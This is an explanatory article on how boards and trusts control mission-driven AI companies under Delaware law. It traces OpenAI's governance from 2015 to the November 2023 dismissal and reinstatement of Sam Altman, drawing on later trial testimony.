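# Mission-controlled AI companies and conflict between their boards and executives

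## Who controls a company, and how a mission can be written into it

A mission-controlled company raises money from investors, but a body with a public purpose chooses most or all of its directors and may put that purpose ahead of profit. Two leading developers of artificial intelligence have this form. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors of the commercial company, OpenAI Group. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) can elect a majority of the board, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the term "mission guardians" for directors or trustees whom investors do not choose and who may override investors for the sake of the mission. They know of only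 three firms that have given such guardians power over investors with sharply different interests: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

The arrangement was tested very publicly in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he was back in the job and most of the directors were leaving. The directors had the legal power to dismiss him, but that power was not enough to make the dismissal last. The law is still the place to start, and for both companies it is mostly that of Delaware, the state where most large American companies incorporate.

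### Stockholders, directors and the chief executive

Stockholders own a corporation's shares and elect its board of directors. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. It normally acts by a majority vote of the directors present, provided that a majority of the full board attends. Its most important decision is choosing the chief executive, whom it can also replace. In the usual arrangement, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it, the chief executive and other senior managers then hire and manage everybody else. The chief executive mostly controls products, contracts and research priorities from day to day, as well as much of what the directors hear about them.

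Stockholders elect directors at an annual meeting. The default rules, in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, give each share one vote and each seat to the candidate with the most votes, so a holder of 51% of the shares normally fills every seat on the board. The same majority can usually remove a director at any time, with or without a reason. The law firm Thompson Hine's *Avoiding Tripwires* explains that the other directors cannot remove a director themselves, although they may fill the seat after the stockholders do. A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive who is also a director, but it cannot remove that person from the board.

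Directors owe fiduciary duties, which means they must act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary corporation, they owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued that because most investors own shares in many companies, Meta's directors should run it for the good of those investors' whole portfolios, which comes close to running it for the good of the economy. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, dismissed the claim because directors serve stockholders as investors in that one firm. Vice Chancellor Laster gave the example of a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a clean, expensive one. If it chooses the dirty process, its owners keep all the savings but bear only a small part of the harm from the pollution.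 He saw remedies in regulation and taxes, and also in company law. Founders who want directors to serve wider interests can write that into the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state.

### What a public benefit corporation adds, and what a charity adds

Delaware offers a ready-made version of such a certificate. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with stockholders and dividends, like an ordinary corporation. But Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires it to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and whatever specific public benefit its certificate names. The section doesn't weight or rank these, so two boards could make opposite decisions about releasing the same product and both comply.

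The statute also gives directors strong protection. Under section 365, a balancing decision satisfies their duties if they were informed, had no personal interest in the outcome, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The stated benefit does not create a duty to members of the public. The Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter also lets any Delaware corporation adopt a clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of duty other than disloyalty, bad faith and a few similar wrongs. Under section 365, a failure to balance by directors without a conflict of interest does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose unless the certificate provides otherwise. In a PBC with such a clause, directors who neglect the mission might therefore face a court order but would rarely have to pay damages.

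Section 367 lets PBC stockholders sue over the balancing rule only if they own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they can instead qualify with shares worth $2 million, if that is less. An ordinary corporation has no such minimum for derivative suits, which stockholders bring on the company's behalf, according to a casebook on H2O. Plaintiffs would need $2 billion of stock in a private company worth $100 billion, but only $2 million if the same company were listed. In either case, people without shares can't sue, even if the directors are supposed to balance their interests, and the stockholders who can sue have a financial interest in the company's profits.

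Outsiders may not learn enough to complain, because a public benefit corporation (PBC) must report on its progress toward the public benefit only to its stockholders, at least every two years, unless its certificate or bylaws require publication. There is also little case law. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) covers the court's first decision addressing PBCs, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, dated 29 July 2026. Anthropic, itself a PBC, judged the form insufficient on its own. The form lets directors weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them.

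A Delaware charity is typically a nonstock corporation, which issues no shares and so has no owners. Instead of stockholders it has "members", who are whoever votes for the board unless the charity's documents set another test. Many charities have a self-perpetuating board, whose directors choose their own successors. Under the default rule, those directors are also the members, so they hold the powers stockholders would have as well as their own. By default, a majority of them can remove a fellow director from the board and, if that director is also the chief executive, from that job on the same day, as OpenAI's directors did with Altman.

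The duties differ too. A charity's directors have no investors to be loyal to. In the case of the OpenAI nonprofit, the board owes its duties to the organisation, its mission and its public beneficiaries, as the California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025) records. Those beneficiaries have no vote, and a group as large as the public can hardly hire a lawyer, so state law gives them one. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", in the words of the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general has the primary responsibility for supervising charities there under California Government Code section 12598. (Confusingly, that section uses "public benefit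 corporation" to mean a type of charity, which has nothing to do with Delaware's PBC.)

This supervision can be effective, but only if an official decides to act. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review of OpenAI in October 2024 in response to news that the nonprofit planned to convert into a for-profit company. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, spent a year on the review, and obtained commitments before agreeing not to object. Stockholders of a PBC have no comparable office to act for them. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's restructuring, based much of its case on the fact that the two attorneys general could enforce the charity's duty to put its mission above everything else, whereas the default rules for a PBC impose no such duty.

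### Three ways to give a mission control

Neither a charity nor an ordinary corporation suits an organisation that expects to need billions of dollars and to put people at risk who will never be its customers. A charity cannot sell shares, and a corporation's directors answer to the people who buy them. Anthropic justifies its own structure by describing a much larger version of Laster's factory problem. It expects AI to create unusually large costs and benefits for outsiders, from national security risks to gains in health, and does not think that laws and social norms have caught up. Its founders also believed that they could lead on safety only if they led in technology and sales, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the company's outside lawyers on the project. The founders therefore wanted both investors' money and a check on investors.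 OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in 2019, when it put a capped-profit company, which limited what investors could earn, under its existing nonprofit board. Fried and Reiter stress that OpenAI had its guardians because it began as a charity, not because it chose them from a range of options.

They also raise the objection that if only one or two developers have guardians, rivals without them can sell any profitable product the guardians turn down. The strength of this objection depends on whether a leading company's restraint changes what the others do. Company law doesn't address that question, but it does offer several tools for putting a mission in control of a single company.

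The simplest arrangement is outright ownership, in which a foundation or trust holds the company's stock and elects the board. Fried and Reiter give Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia as examples of commercial firms that are controlled by mission entities and have no outside investors. This avoids conflict between investors and the mission, but the company also goes without investors' money. To raise that money, the owner has to give up some of the stock.

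Suppose that a foundation holds 60 of a company's 100 shares, enough to fill all seven seats on the board. The company then sells 50 new shares to other investors to pay for computers. The foundation now holds 60 of 150 shares, or 40%, and the other holders can take all seven seats at the next election if they vote together. The foundation's stake may still be worth more than it was before the sale. Boards issue new stock under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, and existing holders have no right to buy enough of it to keep their percentage unless the company's certificate of incorporation grants one. The directors who dilute the foundation may be people it elected who are trying to keep the company in business. When OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would keep control, the UCLA law professor Michael Dorff told Engadget that an ordinary majority of the shares would put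 the nonprofit in charge "at least for a while" (*OpenAI's new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*).

Dorff's preferred alternative was a special class of stock with the right to elect most of the board. Delaware lets a company separate voting rights from economic rights in almost any way. In the seven-seat example, the certificate could create ten shares of mission stock that pay no dividends and elect four directors. The ordinary stockholders, who have a claim on all of the profits, would elect the other three. The company could then sell a billion more ordinary shares, and the holder of the mission stock would still choose four of the seven directors. Only that holder could remove those four without cause. Four votes are enough to appoint or dismiss a chief executive, and the Delaware Code's definition of a "controlling stockholder" covers anyone with the right to select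 a majority of the board, with no minimum economic stake. Founders have long used the same freedom for themselves. At the time of the McRitchie ruling, Mark Zuckerberg had majority control of Meta with 13.6% of its equity because his shares carried ten votes each.

Four seats out of seven is a thin majority, though. If one of the four directors misses a meeting, the vote can tie, and a tied motion fails. If one of them comes to agree with the chief executive, the majority moves to the other side. Once elected, the four also owe the same duties as the other three directors, and a holder who dislikes their decisions can replace them but cannot vote in their place.

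Someone also has to hold the stock that elects directors. The OpenAI Foundation holds OpenAI Group's Class N stock, and because the foundation is a charity, two attorneys general oversee it. Anthropic gave its Class T stock to a purpose trust. In a normal trust, the trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. Delaware recognises such trusts even when the goal is not charitable, under a statute that *House Bill No. 103* revised in August 2025.

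Because this kind of trust has no beneficiary to enforce it, the statute provides for an "enforcer". The trust's terms can name one; otherwise the Court of Chancery appoints one. Somebody with a particular interest in the purpose may ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. A general public interest is not enough, so a trust for the benefit of humanity can be valid even though members of the public cannot go to court over it on that basis. The trust's terms can also give a single person the exclusive right to enforce it, and the section gives the attorney general no role. Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's trust gave the right to enforce to the company itself and to groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough.

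### Legal authority and practical power

The rules described so far determine who can cast a valid vote. Even if four of the seven directors follow every rule and dismiss the chief executive because they consider a new model unsafe, they still have to run the company afterwards.

Directors who dismiss an executive may know less about the company than the executive does. Boards rely largely on what officers and employees tell them, and Delaware law sensibly protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith. An executive can often steer a board without lying, by choosing what goes into its papers. A more distant controller, such as a trust that elects directors but does not sit with them, depends on the information rights it has negotiated. Anthropic's trustees can request what they reasonably need, but the company may withhold some material, for instance to protect customers' confidential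 information.

Investors, computing suppliers and employees can also put pressure on directors by withdrawing their support. Investors who pay in instalments can withhold the next one. An AI developer needs vast computing capacity, so a partner that supplies it has leverage whether or not it has a seat on the board. Employees who hold stock have much of their wealth tied to the company's value, and if enough of them resign, the company loses the knowledge of how to build its models. None of these groups can overturn the directors' vote, but they can quickly make the company worth far less. A director who took the job to steer a leading AI developer may not want to steer one that has lost its funding, computing capacity or staff. Fried and Reiter describe this as the standard critique of mission guardians, that they will do too little under economic pressure.

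Fried and Reiter have the opposite fear, that guardians may do too much and damage both investors and the mission, because they answer to nobody and no one can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to pay people for achieving it. They read both OpenAI in 2023 and Ben & Jerry's as examples. The two complaints are less opposed than they seem, since guardians can only do that kind of damage if their legal authority is real. Three companies are also very few to generalise from, and one of them, Anthropic, had not had a comparable breakdown when the paper came out in May 2026. But the OpenAI case shows the difference between legal and practical power unusually clearly, because staff and investors had no right to elect any of the nonprofit's directors and still got most of the old ones to leave.

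## OpenAI's capped-profit company under a nonprofit board, 2015 to 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a Delaware charity in December 2015, so it had people responsible for protecting its mission before it had any investors for them to override. The founders thought someone other than Google should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they meant, roughly, systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

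### The 2015 nonprofit

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes several of the founders' early plans for who would control the organization. In June 2015 Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and that a five-person board, including Bill Gates, decide how to use it for the good of the world. He thought whoever ran the research team probably shouldn't sit on that board. By November the plan was for Altman, Musk and Sutskever to be directors and to elect two outsiders by majority vote. Staff would need the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk answered that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better.

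They went ahead with the charity, and Altman and Musk became co-chairs. The original certificate of incorporation, quoted in a court filing (OpenAI, 2025), gave the charity's purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". An amended certificate of April 2020 changed the purpose to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and replaced the line about open source with a looser one about distributing the technology. The board was self-perpetuating because a majority of the directors could add or remove directors, according to *Non-profit motives*, a November 2023 article.

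Donors therefore had no vote, although one of them, Musk, mattered a great deal. At the launch, OpenAI announced that donors had committed $1 billion, a figure Musk had pressed for, promising to cover whatever others didn't give. Tax filings show about $133 million in contributions between 2016 and 2020. According to the court ruling published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Musk, who was one of the two chairs, gave roughly $38 million, which is more than a quarter of that total.

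### The dispute over a for-profit arm

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for the computers they needed. In July, Sutskever estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion. He meant this to be encouraging, but $10 billion was about 75 times what OpenAI would collect in donations over five years.

OpenAI (2024) published much of the correspondence that followed, selecting messages that supported its side in a lawsuit Musk had since brought. In July 2017, Brockman wrote in a text message that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer, and added that he and Sutskever agreed. In August, an OpenAI system beat leading professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others it was time for the next step. They spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company.

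In an email of 13 September, Musk proposed a board with four directors appointed by him and three elected by the holders of common stock, initially Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people and his share of the votes fell to about a quarter. However, nobody could join or leave the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore block a new member, so Musk, with four appointees, could have kept his majority for as long as he wanted. He also wanted to be chief executive and to own between 50% and 60% of the equity. Altman testified at the trial in May 2026 that Musk had at first asked for 90%, and had said he might pass the company on to his children (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control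 of company*). According to Piedmont Exedra, Brockman testified that equity mattered but that they could not resolve the question of control.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. In the same email, they told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and that his stated reasons kept changing. They also thought the nonprofit had worked because Altman counterbalanced Musk, which they felt they did badly themselves.

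Musk replied nine minutes later that the others could start their own company or carry on with the nonprofit, and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance. But in his private notes that November, Brockman wrote, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", using "b-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a public mission. He also wrote that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be wrong.

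No court has decided whether these assurances deceived Musk. In 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late and did not decide the question, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The documents make it difficult to describe any of the four as a consistent defender of the nonprofit. According to the ruling on FindLaw, Musk insisted throughout the talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". But OpenAI says that during those talks he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation as OpenAI's proposed successor.

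In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on a path to certain failure against Google. Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Musk's car company, Tesla, suggested that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla as its "cash cow", and Musk then endorsed the idea. The others did not want to work for Tesla, and Musk left the board in February.

Musk left without getting control of OpenAI, but this was partly luck. As a donor, he could threaten to withhold his next payment, much as an investor in a company could. OpenAI has said that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs while Musk held back his money. Without another rich supporter, the founders might have had to accept Musk's terms or shrink the organisation.

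### From the charity down to the operating company

Within weeks of Musk's exit, Altman was working on a new way to raise money. Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk in March 2018 that four or five large companies might invest if OpenAI capped their return at 50 times what they put in. In April Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a short statement of principles. Under the draft, OpenAI owed its primary fiduciary duty to humanity and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

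In March 2019, OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners contribute money or work and share the profits but don't manage it. The investors and employees were limited partners. The nonprofit was the general partner through OpenAI GP LLC, a managing company it wholly owned.

In January 2023, OpenAI Global, LLC replaced OpenAI LP as the vehicle for outside investment. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* describes the full structure as it stood in September 2025. The nonprofit's board was at the top and controlled the for-profit side through OpenAI GP LLC. The nonprofit, the employees and most investors held their stakes through a holding company, which owned the majority of OpenAI Global, the capped-profit operating company.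 Microsoft held a minority economic interest in OpenAI Global. Everyone with a stake was entitled to part of the profits, with the nonprofit paid last but due the largest share.

After creating the partnership, OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property and all of its employees to the lower end of this chain, according to the ruling. The nonprofit kept its board, its right to control the business, and its claim on any profits above the cap.

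OpenAI's agreements put the mission first in unusually strong terms. Every investor and employee accepted in writing that the company's obligation to the Charter came before their financial interests, even if they lost their whole stake. In its operating agreement, OpenAI Global advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Altman told Musk in a 2022 text message that the structure let the board cancel all equity if safety required it.

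Under these terms, an investor would struggle to win a lawsuit over a decision that put safety ahead of profit, but could still refuse to give OpenAI more money afterwards. OpenAI's staff now also had a financial reason to want investment to continue, because the partnership had been designed partly to offer recruits "startup-like equity".

OpenAI also limited the directors' financial interests. Only a minority of them could hold stakes in the partnership at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. The rule was sensible, but OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would decide whether a conflict existed. The rule also covered only equity, although an executive with no shares still has a job, a reputation and plans that a cautious board could upset.

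### What the cap was worth

OpenAI capped the return of its first-round investors at 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million could take out at most $1 billion. The nonprofit was entitled to any return above the cap, so it would receive $500 million if the stake earned $1.5 billion and nothing if it earned $900 million.

A cap like this determines who gets the money if a company succeeds on an enormous scale. It has much less effect on how the company behaves before then, because until investors get near the limit, they gain from each extra dollar of profit just as they would in any other company. OpenAI had to rely on the nonprofit's control of the board to influence that behavior.

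Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, asked what would stop the 100 from becoming 1,000 later on. OpenAI had said that it expected lower multiples in later rounds, but it negotiated each cap separately with the investor and never published them. Altman remarked in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits" by then, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a short compilation of what was publicly known. Microsoft's terms came out years later as evidence in Musk's lawsuit, and they bear him out:

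| Microsoft's investment | Amount | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 at first |

Across the three deals, Microsoft could receive $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, about seven times its money, before any annual increase. In 2023, press reports had mentioned the 20% annual increase, but OpenAI had not acknowledged it. If it compounded, the $60 billion limit would double about every four years and pass $370 billion after ten increases. Irpan's worry was partly right. New investors did get smaller multiples, but the largest of them also got a limit that rose each year.

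An OpenAI representative testified that the total cap for everyone was "north of $250 billion", and that OpenAI had to reach it before the nonprofit shared in the residual returns. With a $250 billion cap, the nonprofit's residual claim would be worth nothing if the business paid out $200 billion over its life, and about $750 billion if it paid out $1 trillion. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger Zvi, reports a similar estimate of the total, about $272 billion, from the finance columnist Matt Levine. It also quotes a calculation, based on an economist's model of AGI, in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion and Microsoft ends up with less than 1% of it.

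Musk's side called the cap illusory, which seems too strong for the original terms but fairer for a limit that grows by a fifth every year. A claim on everything above $250 billion is worth a lot if there is a real chance of building something that transforms the economy, and OpenAI's founders believed there was. Other terms remain unknown, including most other investors' caps and exactly how employees' equity worked. OpenAI removed the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

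### Microsoft and the AGI clause

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI began in 2016, when Microsoft offered it $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. When Altman told Microsoft in March 2018 about plans for a commercial venture, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He wrote that he couldn't imagine they had funded an open effort so that its researchers could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

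Microsoft still invested $1 billion in July 2019. It also agreed to build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and to be the only supplier of cloud computing to both the partnership and the nonprofit. In addition, it received the exclusive right to commercialise one model for a year, and OpenAI could not make that model open source during that year. The nonprofit's certificate still contained its original line about open source at the time, but the words "when applicable" allowed broad exceptions.

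The main protection for the mission in these deals was that Microsoft's rights stopped at AGI. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft would be the preferred partner for commercialising technology short of AGI. Brockman told the magazine that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology, and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. The nonprofit's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's existing licences and other commercial terms would end.

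On paper, a handful of directors could declare by majority vote that OpenAI had reached AGI, and so cut Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, off from the most valuable product in its portfolio. But the draft Charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically-valuable creative work", which leaves a great deal to judgement, and Microsoft would have had every reason to dispute the board's decision. The directors would have depended on OpenAI's own researchers for technical evidence, and they would have been in conflict with the only company supplying OpenAI's computers. The clause was probably more useful as a bargaining chip than as a power the board could exercise without damaging OpenAI. Under the terms agreed in 2025, an independent panel of experts has to verify any such declaration, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

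In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Notes from a meeting of Microsoft executives the following month contain the phrase "we are effectively owning", which the judge presumed to refer to OpenAI. Microsoft, which had replaced a donor who gave a quarter of OpenAI's donations, could not appoint the charity's directors but supplied all of OpenAI's cloud computing.

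### The board before November 2023

The argument for the design was that directors owed their duty to humanity instead of to investors. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises startups, told VentureBeat that OpenAI was trying to add another safeguard by having a majority of directors hold no equity. The structure gave OpenAI about as much legal protection from its investors as a company with investors can have. Investors elected no directors, had agreed in writing that their interests came second, and could not dilute the nonprofit's control by buying more of the company.

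The design protected the mission much less well from the people running the company. In March 2019 the board had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Holden Karnofsky, Reid Hoffman, Tasha McCauley and Zilis). By November 2023 Karnofsky, Hoffman and Zilis had left and Helen Toner of Georgetown University had joined. The same three employees now held three of six seats instead of three of eight, without any change to the rules. The board therefore had a majority without equity only if it counted an employee such as Altman, who by his own account held none.

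The outsiders also had no staff of their own. Everyone who could have checked a safety claim or prepared a paper for them worked for the company they were supposed to oversee. OpenAI later acknowledged that the structure made it difficult for the nonprofit to do more than control the for-profit, and proposed giving the nonprofit a leadership team and employees. OpenAI was then arguing for a restructuring and had reason to stress the old structure's faults, but the transfer of all the nonprofit's employees in 2019 supports the point.

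Altman's position made this worse. OpenAI's court filing describes him as a director of the nonprofit and, from 2019, its chief executive, so he ran both the nonprofit and the business it supervised. He had advised against this overlap in June 2015. Musk, whom Sutskever and Brockman had valued as a counterweight, had also left, and nobody of similar standing had replaced him.

Altman was also not committed to keeping the board in control. In February 2022, 21 months before the board tried to use its authority, he shared restructuring plans with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The plans were meant to deal with the "challenges" of having a nonprofit in charge as OpenAI became more commercial. One objective was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. The stated reason was to reduce "private benefit risk", the legal danger a charity runs when its activities enrich private parties.

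The board could still remove Altman, but with all six directors present, a motion required four votes, so the three outside directors needed Brockman or Sutskever to vote with them.

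## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, November 2023

In November 2023 six people sat on the board of the OpenAI nonprofit. Sam Altman was chief executive, Greg Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board.

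Much of the evidence about their reasons comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever gave sworn pretrial testimony in October 2025. In May 2026 he testified to the jury in person, and Murati, Toner and McCauley testified by video. All four had their own conduct to defend. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not have to decide whether Altman had misled his board.

### How the majority formed

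Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition, which a user of the forum LessWrong posted as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors then left in quick succession, which gave him his chance.

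Sutskever took his concerns to Toner. Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that she described this as the starting point of the dismissal. After some discussion, the outside directors asked him for screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo, and on its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman, who he thought would "just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

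The directors had some reason for secrecy, because they needed every vote and Toner's seat was already in question. In October she had co-written a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI, and Altman had complained to her about it. Sutskever thought the paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point supported asking her to leave the board. If a friend of Altman had replaced her, a vote to dismiss him would have split three to three.

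But secrecy also meant that nobody checked the memo properly. Sutskever testified that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He also repeated a claim that Y Combinator, the startup programme Altman once ran, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. The memo named several colleagues the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever didn't know whether anyone had interviewed them and recalled no discussion of it with the other directors. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

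Murati did support the general complaint when she testified. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Toner and McCauley had also lost patience with him for their own reasons. The memo is therefore unlikely to have misled the directors about the overall pattern, although some of its individual stories may be wrong.

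### From Friday to the following Wednesday

On Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was dismissed. In a public statement, OpenAI (2023) announced that a "deliberative review process" had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board's work. The directors gave no examples. They expected a smooth transition under Murati, with Brockman staying on as president and reporting to the chief executive. Brockman quit the same day. Three more people followed him, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

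The law firm WilmerHale later found that the directors had not warned the company's key stakeholders about the dismissal. Microsoft had to react to it without preparation.

On Saturday 18 November, the directors began to hear that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", McCauley testified (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). In a meeting during these first days, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent, though she put it more bluntly. He said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that this was definitely not such a case.

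Toner's answer was legally defensible, because the directors owed their duty to the charity's mission rather than to the company's survival. But it was unlikely to calm several hundred people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

That weekend the board also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI. This account comes from one participant, Sutskever, recalling the events two years later. He placed the discussion on Saturday or possibly Sunday, and remembered a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made contact first. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who help lead Anthropic, and recalled that they were excited but raised practical obstacles, though he could not say what these were. He said he was very unhappy about the idea, while the other directors were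 "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended almost at once.

On Sunday 19 November, the directors were negotiating with Altman while they looked for someone to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Toner testified that Murati did not want the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Field describes in detail the 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between that evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to "a configuration" that he and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already rejected. Murati told him that the directors had explained their reasons to her and remained convinced. Altman asked why, in that case, they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". According to the messages, Murati had rehired Altman by then, and D'Angelo knew it.

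The directors chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as their second interim chief executive. In a statement, they defended the dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On Monday 20 November, Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join. OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to accept. According to early counts, about 700 of roughly 770 employees signed it, and Field gives a later figure of more than 750. The letter said that the board's conduct had "undermined our mission and company", and it objected to the replacement of Murati, who had been the first to sign. Sutskever, who had done more than anyone to bring about Altman's dismissal,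 also signed, three days after it was announced.

The two sides reached a settlement late on Tuesday 21 November in California, already Wednesday on the east coast. Altman returned as chief executive, and Brockman came back with him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman did not regain his board seat for another three and a half months. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the jury that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

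### Why the directors wanted him out

The board publicly cited Altman's lack of candour, and the testimony supplies some of the examples that its November statement left out. Toner learned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT when she saw screenshots on Twitter, and was not surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing things. Field lists Altman's stake in OpenAI's startup fund among the matters on which he allegedly misled the directors or left something out. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns" that included lies, resistance to oversight and warnings from senior staff. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

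None of the four who signed has testified that the board had seen something dangerous in OpenAI's research, although many people suspected this at the time. Their safety complaint is about procedure. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky models before release. Toner testified that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 without such a review and that Altman told the directors the model did not need one, according to Local News Matters (2026). She had also learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the panel's approval.

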